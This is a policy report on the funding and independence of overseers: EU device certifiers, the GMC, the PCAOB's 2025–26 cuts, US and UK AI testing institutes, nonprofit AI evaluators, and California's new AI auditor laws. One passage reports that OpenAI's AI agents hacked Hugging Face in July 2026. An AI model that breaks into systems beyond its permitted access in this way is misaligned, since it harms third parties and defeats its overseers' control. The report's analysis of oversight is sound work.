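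The European court's rule gave certifiers only a weak incentive to investigate. A certifier that must investigate only when it has evidence of wrongdoing is safer not looking for any. Liability to patients makes mistakes more expensive for a certifier, but the women waited more than a decade for the French judgment, and few businesses change how they work because of a lawsuit they might lose in ten years.

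### Stricter rules and too few certifiers

Other evidence suggested that the problem went beyond one deceived certifier. In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of a fictitious hip implant with the same flaws as a model already withdrawn for poisoning patients with metal debris. They found certifiers willing to approve it.

The EU responded by supervising the certifiers more closely. In 2013, European and national officials began to assess notified bodies jointly, so a lenient country could no longer approve its own certifiers unchallenged. Some bodies lost the right to certify or gave it up. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 required every notified body to apply again under stricter standards. It also required stronger clinical evidence from manufacturers, rotation of auditors, and a surprise audit of each manufacturer at least once every five years.

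Europe had around 80 notified bodies for medical devices before the scandal. When the new regulation took effect in May 2021, only about 20 had qualified under it. Manufacturers had to renew the certificates of devices that had been on sale for years. By October 2022 they had submitted 8,120 applications, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Nearly 23,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. Processing an application often took 13 to 18 months.

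Such a queue can also harm patients. Heart specialists reported that manufacturers were withdrawing equipment for children with rare conditions because they sold too few units to justify the cost of a new certificate. In March 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to get new certificates if they applied in time. Devices certified under the old rules could therefore remain on sale more than a decade after the EU had judged those rules inadequate.

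The number of qualified bodies had recovered to about 50 by 2025. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation. The proposal would replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews in proportion to risk, allow more remote audits and lower some fees for small companies. The European Parliament and national governments must approve the changes. Remote audits would save time and travel, but auditors would be less likely to find physical evidence such as containers of industrial silicone.

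Certifiers complete fewer reviews when each one is more rigorous, because the same few experts do them all. If a thorough review takes three times as long, a certifier with the same staff can finish only a third as many. Legislators who raise the standard without paying for more reviewers must accept a queue, a shortage of products or an exemption for old ones. The EU experienced some of all three.

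However, the shortage of certifiers probably did more than any conflict-of-interest rule to protect notified bodies from pressure by their clients, because a manufacturer that has waited 18 months for a certifier is unlikely to leave over difficult questions. A government could get the same protection without the long wait by assigning certifiers to manufacturers, as Gujarat does with pollution auditors.

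Nobody has shown that the stricter regulation made devices safer. For a long time, Europe had no public record that would let researchers compare device failures before and after the regulation, and the first parts of Eudamed, the EU's device database, became compulsory only in May 2026.

### When doctors stopped electing their regulator

Britain's General Medical Council (GMC) licenses and disciplines doctors rather than hospitals or devices. Parliament created it in 1858, and doctors controlled it for most of its history. In the 1990s, doctors elected just over half of its 104 members, and only about a quarter of the members were lay people.

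Two scandals discredited this arrangement. Surgeons at the Bristol Royal Infirmary kept performing heart surgery on babies despite unusually high death rates. Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered about 250 patients. The GMC had known since 1976 that Shipman had forged prescriptions to feed an addiction to pethidine, an opioid, but had only sent him a warning letter.

Dame Janet Smith, the judge who led the Shipman inquiry, concluded in 2004 that the GMC had been too inclined to protect doctors. Part of the reason was that members elected by doctors tended to see themselves as doctors' representatives. The council had shrunk to 35 members in 2003, including 14 lay people, but elected doctors still had a majority.

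Since January 2009, council members have been appointed through an independent process instead of elected. Half are lay people, and the council has had 12 members since 2013. At about the same time as the change in appointments, the GMC began to judge cases on the balance of probabilities instead of beyond reasonable doubt, handed its hearings to a separate tribunal service in 2012, and started regularly checking every doctor's fitness to practise. A public body now called the Professional Standards Authority reviews the GMC's work and can challenge lenient decisions in court.

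Doctors still fund the GMC through compulsory fees. Like stockbrokers under FINRA, they cannot switch to a more lenient regulator, so the fees give them less influence than elections to the GMC's council did.

There is little evidence that the public trusted the new council more. In Ipsos MORI polls, about nine in ten Britons said they trusted doctors to tell the truth, both in 2004, soon after the worst of the Shipman revelations, and in 2009. Trust in doctors had little room to rise, and it is different from trust in their regulator. Complaints to the GMC roughly doubled between 2007 and 2012. More people may have thought complaining was worthwhile, but complaints about other public services were rising too.

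It is also hard to show that patients became safer. The reforms overlapped and applied to the whole country, so researchers have no comparison group and cannot separate the effect of lay members from the effects of the lower standard of proof or the regular checks.

Meanwhile, doctors' trust in the GMC fell. Its own tribunal had suspended Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee convicted of manslaughter over a child's death in an understaffed hospital, but in 2018 the GMC went to court to have her struck off the register instead. Thousands of doctors protested, and the Court of Appeal restored the suspension. A regulator can be firmer when the profession no longer controls it, but it also depends on that profession to report mistakes honestly. After the case, many doctors said they would be more reluctant to write theirs down.

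The GMC's reform is therefore good evidence that a country can end regulated people's control of their regulator without replacing the regulator, but much weaker evidence that doing so wins trust.

### The Joint Commission and health AI

American hospitals use AI to read scans, draft notes and predict which patients will deteriorate. The Food and Drug Administration reviews some of these tools as medical devices, but many reach patients without its approval. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used sepsis warning program from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software. The program missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It performed much worse than Epic had reported, so a hospital relying on the company's figures would have overestimated its accuracy.

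The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit, proposes to fill this gap with private standards and testing. The Mayo Clinic, Duke and Stanford were among its founders in 2021, and Microsoft and Google joined early. CHAI originally planned a national network of "assurance laboratories", many of them at large academic hospitals, that would test AI products and publish the results.

In June 2025 the Joint Commission and CHAI announced a partnership, and that September they published their first guidance, which was voluntary. They recommended that hospitals put someone in charge of AI, tell patients when it affects their care, protect patients' data, test tools for errors and bias, train staff, monitor performance after installation, and report safety problems confidentially to an outside body. Local monitoring is sensible because a tool can work well in one hospital and badly in another.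 The partners also planned more detailed manuals and a certificate for hospitals that follow them.

The Joint Commission accredits most American hospitals, so its voluntary guidance has unusual influence. Because accreditors may demand more than Medicare does, the Commission could make its AI guidance mandatory for thousands of hospitals without a legislative vote.

The main objection is that large organisations would write rules that suit themselves. Republican members of Congress complained in 2024 that CHAI's laboratories could let big technology companies and hospital systems judge the products of smaller rivals. Two federal health officials gave up their non-voting seats on CHAI's board that year. In October 2025 the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, told Politico that the Trump administration did not support CHAI and did not want it to become a cartel. CHAI replies that its roughly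 3,000 member organisations include start-ups and patients' groups, and its work is open to them.

Members of a large organisation do not necessarily have equal influence. A start-up with ten employees can join a working group, but Microsoft can send people to all of them. The rules might favour large companies even if everyone acted in good faith, because testing a tool separately at every hospital costs a big supplier a small share of its revenue and could ruin a small one. But weak rules would suit many suppliers, large and small, and some of the complaints about a cartel come from people who want less oversight of any kind.

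Hospitals also have conflicts of interest. Several of CHAI's founders both develop and buy AI tools, and a hospital that has spent millions on a tool may not want to report that it fails. The Joint Commission will have another certificate to sell to the hospitals it inspects. After 75 years of accrediting hospitals, it still lacks good evidence that its main certificate saves lives. It could avoid the same lack of evidence for the AI certificate by introducing it in a random half of the hospitals that apply, then comparing how often the tools in each half go wrong.

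## What happens when an overseer loses its funding or its independence from government?

An overseer can have good legal powers and still lack the money, staff or political freedom to use them. Events at the PCAOB since 2025 are a useful test, because it lost most of its leaders despite having a steady income that no audit firm could withhold.

### Six ways to pay for oversight

Whoever can reduce an overseer's income has some influence over it, even if they never use the power.

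| Source of money | Example | Who can cut it | What the body is tempted to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | State hospital inspectors | Legislature and ministers | Avoid findings that embarrass the government |
| Compulsory levy on a whole industry | PCAOB | Whoever approves the levy | Please that agency, or ask for more than it needs |
| Licence fees | General Medical Council | Licensees who leave, or the state if it lowers the fee | Keep bad licensees |
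| Payment per audit | Gujarat's old audit scheme | The auditee | Go easy on the client |
| Philanthropy | METR, which tests AI models | Donors | Study what donors care about |
| Free access or computing credits | METR again | The developer under test | Stay on good terms with the developer |

The number of payers matters as much as the type of payment. The General Medical Council loses almost no fee income when it strikes off one doctor. But if a state licensed five AI auditors and relied on their fees to fund its oversight, revoking one licence would cost it a fifth of that income.

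Philanthropic funding can bias an overseer in the opposite direction from fees paid by the companies it audits. Donors who fear AI may prefer alarming results, and an evaluator that keeps finding models safe may struggle to justify another grant. The drawback of a levy is that companies must keep paying it even when the overseer wastes their money.

### How the PCAOB lost its leaders

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that the change did not qualify for the fast-track process the bill was using, and the Senate dropped the provision. The PCAOB survived because of a procedural rule, and its independent income did little to protect it.

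The SEC could change the PCAOB without Congress. In July 2025 the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, asked the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she left on 22 July. The next day Atkins announced that the SEC would probably consider board members' pay when it reviewed the next budget. The board proposed cutting its own salaries by 20% that October, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). By December it had agreed to cut the chair's salary by 52% and the other members' by 42%.

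*PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (Soyoung Ho, 2025) reports that the PCAOB's total budget for 2026 was $362.1 million, down 9.4%. The levy on listed companies and brokers fell by 18.4% to $306 million, and the PCAOB planned to cut its staff from 864 to 817. Because the PCAOB had been spending about 6% less than its 2025 budget allowed, the new budget was only about 4% below actual spending.

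The SEC approved the budget on 22 January 2026 and announced four new board members eight days later. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, retired in 2019 after 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the four largest audit firms (CPA Practice Advisor, *SEC and PCAOB Enforcement Plummets*, 2026). In November 2026 the board approved a further cut, to $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). That budget also needs the SEC's approval.

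### The argument over the cuts

Atkins had complained about board members' pay since 2007. Before the cuts, the chair earned $672,676 and the other four members $546,891 each, far more than the heads of most federal agencies. Atkins said the new salaries, about $323,000 for the chair and $317,000 for the other members, fitted "the ethos of public service", CFO Dive reports. He also argued that the PCAOB should justify its spending because the levy works like a tax on listed companies, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026).

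Pay attracted much of the attention, but reducing five board salaries saves only about $1.3 million a year, or 3% of the $37.6 million cut. The lower salaries may matter more for recruitment. Kara Stein, a board member whom the SEC then replaced, pointed out that the law lets the PCAOB match private-sector pay so that it can regulate a complicated profession. A senior audit partner in mid-career would probably have to take a large pay cut to join the board now, while a retired partner would not.

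In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, Christina Ho, another departing member, made a fuller case for spending less. The budget had grown by about 40% between 2022 and 2025, and the PCAOB had underspent by more than 7% a year on average since 2018. The underspending is the best evidence for the government's side, because an overseer that regularly asks for money it does not use is charging companies too much.

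Her other arguments are weaker. She complained that about 27% of enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025 were for minor offences, such as failing to file forms, but those orders produced only 6% of the penalties and probably took up much less than 27% of investigators' time. She also argued that if rising fault rates in audits had justified hiring inspectors, falling rates should justify cutting them. But if the extra inspections caused the fall, cutting inspectors could reverse it.

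She blamed aggressive inspections and enforcement for a nearly 25% drop since 2021 in the number of American audit firms registered with the PCAOB. Fewer firms could leave small companies with less choice. However, DeFond and Lennox had found that the small auditors that left the market after 2002 tended to be worse than those that stayed. The recent departures could therefore have helped investors as well as harmed them, depending on which firms left, and this can't be determined from the total alone.

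Critics think the PCAOB's new leadership is abandoning the board's duty to investors. Under Williams, the board had proposed rules requiring auditors to do more to detect fraud and illegal acts, and audit firms opposed them as a burden. After the change of board, the law firm Parker Poe told clients that auditors could expect milder inspection results and fewer enforcement cases. The government's intervention therefore benefited the audit profession, whether or not that was the purpose.

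### What has changed so far

The PCAOB completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and penalties for bad audits fell by half to $17.6 million, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Actions Against Accounting and Auditing Firms and PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. Brattle, a consulting firm, estimates that the PCAOB brought 84% of the year's actions and imposed 98% of its penalties before Williams left on 22 July. That is about 31 actions in the first seven months and six in the last five.

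The PCAOB still had its larger 2025 budget when enforcement fell, so a lack of money cannot explain the decline. The change of leader probably does, along with some disruption. Enforcement often slows when an agency changes leaders, and a 43-day government shutdown that autumn hampered both regulators. Penalties under Williams had also been unusually high, making up 75% of all those in the PCAOB's 23-year history, so some decline was likely under almost any successor.

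Funding may matter more from now on. *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025* (Soyoung Ho, 2026) reports that the 2026 budget cut the enforcement division's funding by 15%. It also reports Brattle's prediction that penalties could fall by as much as 85% in 2026 if enforcement returns to its level before Williams. The new five-year plan would focus investigations on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. This would prevent pointless cases about paperwork, but careless auditors could also escape investigation if their clients' accounts happened to be honest.

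Inspections may change too. The SEC's chief accountant has suggested that inspectors focus more on firms' systems for managing quality and less on individual audits. This would be cheaper, but it resembles the approach that failed with PIP's breast implants, where a certifier approved the factory's quality system but never tested the silicone. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that in June 2026 the PCAOB also proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. Without those evaluations, relying more on the firms' controls would be harder to defend. In August the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

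It is too early to know whether audits have become worse, and the PCAOB's own figures may not be enough to tell. If inspectors report fewer faults next year, the cause could be better audits or more lenient inspectors. Researchers will need measures that the PCAOB does not control, such as how often companies later correct their accounts.

### How far a levy protects an overseer

The levy protected the PCAOB from audit firms, and it may also have softened the government's cuts. The SEC had lost about 15% of its staff since early 2025, while the PCAOB planned to reduce its own by about 5% during 2026.

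A levy gives an overseer little protection from the agency that approves it. The SEC controls both the PCAOB's budget and its board, and could use both to change the PCAOB's priorities. Board members' staggered terms are meant to stop any one government from choosing them all, but they achieve little if the SEC can remove four of the five members in one day.

Even money from a private levy can fall under federal budget rules. Soyoung Ho (2026), in *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*, reports that the White House budget office applied automatic federal spending cuts to the PCAOB, which had to hold back 5.7% of its 2026 budget, or $20.6 million. The effect was small because the PCAOB could use $22.8 million it had held back in 2025.

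Congress could set the levy by a multi-year formula, or require the SEC to publish its reasons for any cut. Protecting board members' jobs would be harder, since the Supreme Court struck down their protection from dismissal in 2010. An American overseer's funding can therefore be better protected from the government than its leaders' jobs, and in 2025 the leaders' job security mattered more than the funding.

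If an overseer were completely independent, nobody could correct it if it wasted its levy or pursued trivial cases. Voters had also chosen a president who promised less regulation, and a government that openly changes an overseer's priorities has not necessarily captured it. An overseer is closer to being captured if it stops looking for problems, or stops reporting them, because the results would displease politicians or the industry. The PCAOB still inspects audits, so the evidence for capture is incomplete, but the sharp fall in enforcement and the loss of the investor advocate are reasons for concern.

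### When public inspectors run short

Cuts to the public staff who supervise a private checker attract less attention than cuts to the checker itself. The SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant, whose head helps supervise the PCAOB, was among the units that lost about 40% of their staff. The SEC has asked the PCAOB for quarterly meetings and written updates, but the fewer staff it has to review what the PCAOB reports, the more it must rely on those reports being accurate.

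Medicare has had the same problem for longer. The state inspectors who did its hospital backchecks also had to inspect nursing homes. A Senate committee reported in 2023 that 32 state agencies had at least a fifth of their nursing-home inspector posts vacant, and that more than a quarter of the country's nursing homes were overdue for their yearly inspection. Congress had kept federal funding for inspections almost unchanged for years while wages rose.

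Backchecks of hospitals were easy to cut in these conditions, because privately accredited hospitals had at least had some inspection, unlike nursing homes that were overdue for one. At the 2019 rate, an accredited hospital could expect a backcheck once every 34 years on average, so the prospect of one would hardly have changed an accreditor's behaviour.

### Government AI institutes

The American government tests AI models through a small centre in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Developers share their models with the centre voluntarily.

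Congress set aside $10 million for the centre in the 2026 fiscal year, out of $55 million for NIST's work on AI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The PCAOB's budget is 36 times the centre's $10 million. IFP, an American think tank, put the centre's operating budget at $15 million and estimated that it would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the government asks of it in its AI plan.

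ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the American centre's $10 million budget. The institute had also recruited more than 100 technical staff by 2025. This is close to what IFP thinks the American centre needs, so the estimate is plausible. But the British institute is part of a government ministry and depends on ministers' support too. In February 2025, ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and told it not to work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its funding, so comparing budgets would not show this change.

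In Washington, the centre's proposed funding has risen while its independence has shrunk. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration proposed raising the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million for the 2027 fiscal year, while cutting NIST's overall budget, excluding projects requested by individual members of Congress, by more than a quarter. In June 2026, officials told the centre to pause public reports on the models it reviewed, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The pause was supposed to last while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI, but the centre was still not publishing in November.

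Its leadership has also been unstable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. A second director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

Some people welcome the closer tie because it could bring the centre more influence and money, and a centre that the president ignores will not stop a dangerous release. But officials could use its findings privately while the public saw none of them, and a company whose model did badly could appeal to the White House before anyone else heard about the result. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell without published reports.

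The centre's weak legal position makes all this possible. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* stresses that its duties are not written into law, so more money would not by itself give it authority. In June 2026, a House committee voted for a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorising money only permits Congress to provide it later. Requiring the centre to publish results by a deadline might protect its independence more than authorising a larger sum.

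Both parties to these tests have reasons to want a stronger centre. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A respected government test could reassure OpenAI's customers, but a developer may also find voluntary agreements with a federal centre more comfortable than compulsory inspection.

An underfunded public body also has to rely on outside expertise. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds data and tests for AI developers, released a test made with the centre, with 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject and that Scale offered to build similar tests in other fields. Scale wants the government to interpret the results, which is a sensible division of work. But Meta, which develops frontier models, bought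 49% of Scale in 2025, so the government will need enough experts of its own to judge whether such a test is rigorous enough for Meta's models and fair to its competitors.

### Donations, credits and access

Nonprofit evaluators can avoid relying on government appropriations or audit fees, but they still depend on the companies they study. After OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the nonprofit METR worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The credits were worth about 5% of METR's yearly operating budget, which the charity-data site Impala puts at roughly $8.2 million.

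Unlike cash, METR's credits can buy only the supplier's products. Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR used a model from the same family as some of the agents it was investigating. An evaluator with cash could have chosen a competitor's model, although OpenAI might not have let its confidential records leave the company.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR stood by its conclusions but admitted that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. The admission is credible because it reflects badly on METR, and few paid auditors publish anything similar. It also shows why refusing payment is not enough to make an overseer independent. For METR, V in the auditor's calculation is the value of future access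 rather than of a client's future business, and the developer can withdraw access just as easily.

METR does not accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, or gifts made at their direction. Its money comes from foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. Its earlier rules were looser. *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, by METR's head, describes accepting donations from company employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding. Barnes also wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring while AI companies were offering rapidly rising pay. Refusing employees' donations therefore costs METR money it could use, since some of the people most willing to pay for outside scrutiny work at the companies.

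The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage launched in January 2026, accepts computing credits but no cash from frontier developers, though it does take money from their non-executive employees. At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to fund 14 staff for two years, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). At the planned rate of spending, the money raised would last about 14 months.

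AVERI develops auditing standards but does not conduct audits, so its donors cannot buy a lenient verdict on a model, though they may still influence what it recommends. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards auditors could check compliance with, and Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification organisations. Both would gain if governments adopted AVERI's ideas, but they may have donated because they already agreed with those ideas.

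Philanthropy can provide large sums quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our funding*, the foundation Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million in October 2026 to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. That grant is more than twice the American centre's yearly allocation. The same foundation has made several of Epoch AI's other large grants and also supports AVERI. If it changed its priorities, several organisations that try to be independent of AI companies could lose money at the same time.

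### Would pooled funding help?

A funding pool collects money from several payers and lets someone else decide which evaluators receive it. METR already receives grants from pooled charitable funds, including one run by Longview Philanthropy, a group that advises donors. Such a fund protects an evaluator if one donor loses interest. It gives less protection if the donors have similar views or if their wealth depends on the same technology shares.

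A pool funded by AI companies could be larger and more dependable. It would work like the central fund in the Gujarat experiment, so a developer could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. If companies paid in proportion to their revenue or computing power, small developers would pay less than the largest ones.

The main difficulty is that very few companies develop frontier AI. The PCAOB's levy falls on thousands of listed companies, so its budget depends little on any one of them. If six developers contributed equally to a voluntary pool, one could remove a sixth of its budget by leaving, and would be most tempted to do so just after a damaging report. The payments would have to be compulsory, and the developers should have no say in how the pool spends them.

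Computing credits could go through the same pool. A law could require each developer to supply a fixed amount every year, and the pool's managers could share it among evaluators. METR would no longer depend on the company it was investigating for credits. But it would still need that company's permission to enter the building and read the records, so pooling would remove only part of the pressure unless the law also gave evaluators a right of access.

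Someone must also set the size of the levy and appoint the pool's managers. If one agency did both, the pool would have the PCAOB's weakness. A legislature could instead fix the levy for five years and divide the appointments between several bodies, although a later legislature could change either. The legislature could also let the pool keep a year's spending in reserve, so evaluators could finish and publish work already under way if the government cut off new money.

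## What do new AI laws ask of outside auditors?

In July 2026 Illinois passed the first American law that requires AI companies to hire outside auditors. California followed in September with two laws about who may do such audits, but neither requires any company to be audited. In both states, companies will choose and pay their own auditors. The EU has relied on privately paid certifiers for decades and has extended the system to some AI products, although most makers of high-risk AI will assess themselves.

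### California's registry and its verifiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, as Fox-Sowell reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Both laws give new duties to the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's technology department.

SB 813 lets the agency designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must develop the application requirements, the selection criteria and the procedures for removing an IVO by 1 January 2028, but the first designation could come later. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether those are good enough.

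An IVO's operations and management must be independent of the company it assesses, and the company may not control its conclusions. The company may pay the IVO "at reasonable market rates", but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out the crudest kind of bribe, but it does much less to stop an IVO from being lenient to win repeat business, as New York's garages were.

The agency can suspend or remove an IVO for conflicts of interest, misleading reports, poor records or weak cybersecurity, among other reasons. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and changes to its funding. The law doesn't require IVOs to publish their findings about individual companies.

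AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register with the agency before selling or carrying out an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. Registration mostly involves disclosing the auditor's contact details, certifications and procedures, along with a description of its services of up to 500 words. No official tests the auditor's competence beforehand.

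The rules on independence are more specific than those for IVOs. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess systems they helped build or have a financial interest in the auditee beyond reasonable pay for the audit. Anyone who had a material role in the subject of the audit must wait 12 months after leaving the company before auditing it, and nobody working on the audit may negotiate for a job with the auditee.

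An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The legislature dropped that rule, so auditors can seek a job with a client as soon as the audit ends. Credit analysts rated their future employers more favorably before joining them, which suggests that the rule was worth keeping.

The auditor gives its report to the company it audits, not to the state or the public. The report must describe any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, which helps a reader distinguish a clean result from one that reflects a narrow inspection. But the law gives auditors no right of access, and the reader will usually be the company that restricted what the auditor could see.

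Members of the public can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the agency, which may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. For licensed accountants, the state accountancy board investigates complaints, and the law treats those who follow their profession's standards as meeting its rules on independence and reporting.

### Who pays California's overseer?

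SB 813 provides no money and no power to charge fees, although earlier versions would have let the overseer charge applicants. AB 1405 allows registration fees up to the reasonable cost of running the register, but the agency can spend them only when the legislature appropriates them.

The fees may not be enough to fund the register. In August 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 20 auditors registered, each would have to pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year to cover that. Small specialists probably couldn't afford this, though large accounting firms could, so the state will have to subsidise the register, run it for less or accept a market of big firms.

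Business groups called AB 1405 premature because the field had no agreed standards and too few qualified people. The accountancy board worried about overlapping regulators and inconsistent audits. The legislature responded in part by delaying the start from 2027 to 2029, and the exemption for accountants reduces the overlap, but neither change sets a standard for a good AI audit.

The bigger uncertainty is whether developers will hire auditors. SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire an IVO, and AB 1405 regulates audits without requiring them. An early version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, and several bills on chatbots and automated decisions had similar clauses. As of July 2026, none of those requirements had become law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's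 *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The committee's staff thought the main obstacle was the lack of a system for deciding who could audit and by what standards. On that view, California has sensibly built the profession before requiring developers to use it, though the profession may stay small until they have to.

### Should a certificate protect a company in court?

In March 2025, state senator Jerry McNerney rewrote his bill SB 813 as a plan for private AI certifiers called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. The attorney general would designate them for three years at a time. Anyone sued for injury or property damage caused by a certified AI model or application could use the certificate as a complete defence, except against a claim of intentional misconduct.

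Fathom, the nonprofit whose polls found strong support for independent experts, sponsored the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) records that Fathom told the legislature that only a handful of organisations, itself included, could qualify as certifiers. So at that stage Fathom stood to gain a role for itself as well as a policy it believed in.

Supporters of California's Senate Bill 813 thought protection from lawsuits would bring companies into a voluntary system. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary agencies, and that independent experts could keep standards current while answering to the government. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill for managing risk without heavy regulation, but warned legislators not to decide too early who should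 certify.

The Judiciary Committee's staff thought the protection would weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose a product has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm through its maker's carelessness. A company that must pay for the harm expects to lose $10 million a year, so it gains by spending $3 million on a precaution that halves the risk. A company with immunity saves nothing by taking the precaution, so it will take it only if the certifier requires it. Safety then depends on the certifier thinking of every precaution in advance, including those against risks nobody knew about when it issued the certificate.

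The protection also covered companies that used a certified product. The staff gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue that company or the developer. A company using a certified product would also have a reason not to look for faults, because knowing about them might make its conduct look intentional.

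Staff expected competing AI certifiers to lower their standards to attract clients, and researchers have measured the same behaviour in garages and rating agencies. A liability shield would probably make this worse, since a certificate that blocks lawsuits is worth far more to a careless company than one that only impresses customers.

Trial lawyers, consumer and children's advocates, and technology companies all opposed the bill. Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a company could already tell a court that it had followed good standards. Three advocacy groups objected to handing public authority to private bodies, and noted that the bill seemed to require the attorney general to designate at least one certifier even if no applicant was good enough. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted the state to use established standards bodies instead, and complained that the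 bill gave industry too little say.

McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Under such a presumption, a court assumes the developer was careful until the other side produces evidence that it wasn't. People who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the change removed most of the protection. The presumption could still have discouraged people with little evidence from suing, which matters because developers hold most of the evidence about how their models were built.

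The Senate's appropriations committee stopped the bill in May 2025. McNerney revived it in January 2026 without the presumption. The final law provides only that an audit under its standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. This is close to what the trial lawyers had wanted. An audit can also count against a company, since an injured person could point to faults that the auditor reported and the company ignored.

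Removing the protection was probably right, because no one knew much about how good the certifiers were. But it left developers with few reasons to volunteer. They might want to reassure customers, win government contracts or prepare for a future law. Those benefits may be enough for a company that already has a good safety record, but the companies that most need checking have the least to gain from it.

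### From a commission to an agency

The January 2026 version created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission to choose the certifiers, now called IVOs. Fathom compared the plan to the private board that writes American accounting standards and to LEED, a label for green buildings. TechNet objected that the bill "lacks clear incentives and sufficient guardrails", according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The complaint about incentives arose partly because the shield had been removed. The state Senate passed the bill 31 to 7.

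In June McNerney expanded the commission's duties. It would write two standards for each kind of AI, a minimum for compliance with state law and a stricter one for companies that wanted to show they exceeded the minimum. Its seven members would represent large and small AI businesses, academia, civil society, workers, accountants and the attorney general. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked that a standing body could update the standards, whereas technical rules in a statute might be obsolete before they took effect.

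The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the commission's seven members could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It noted that established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists. The Chamber was right about the members' expertise, but they could have relied on the working groups that the bill already required. The Chamber also asked whether the commission's standards would be advice or binding rules, and whether companies could challenge them. TechNet feared that states would create conflicting systems, and mentioned an IVO bill in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. Virginia has so far legislated only for a study of the idea.

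In August, the Assembly removed the commission from the bill, gave its job to the existing agency, and dropped the two levels of standards. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that the Assembly amended the bill on the 13th, 24th and 26th, and passed it by 67 votes to 6 on the 30th. The Senate then agreed with no votes against.

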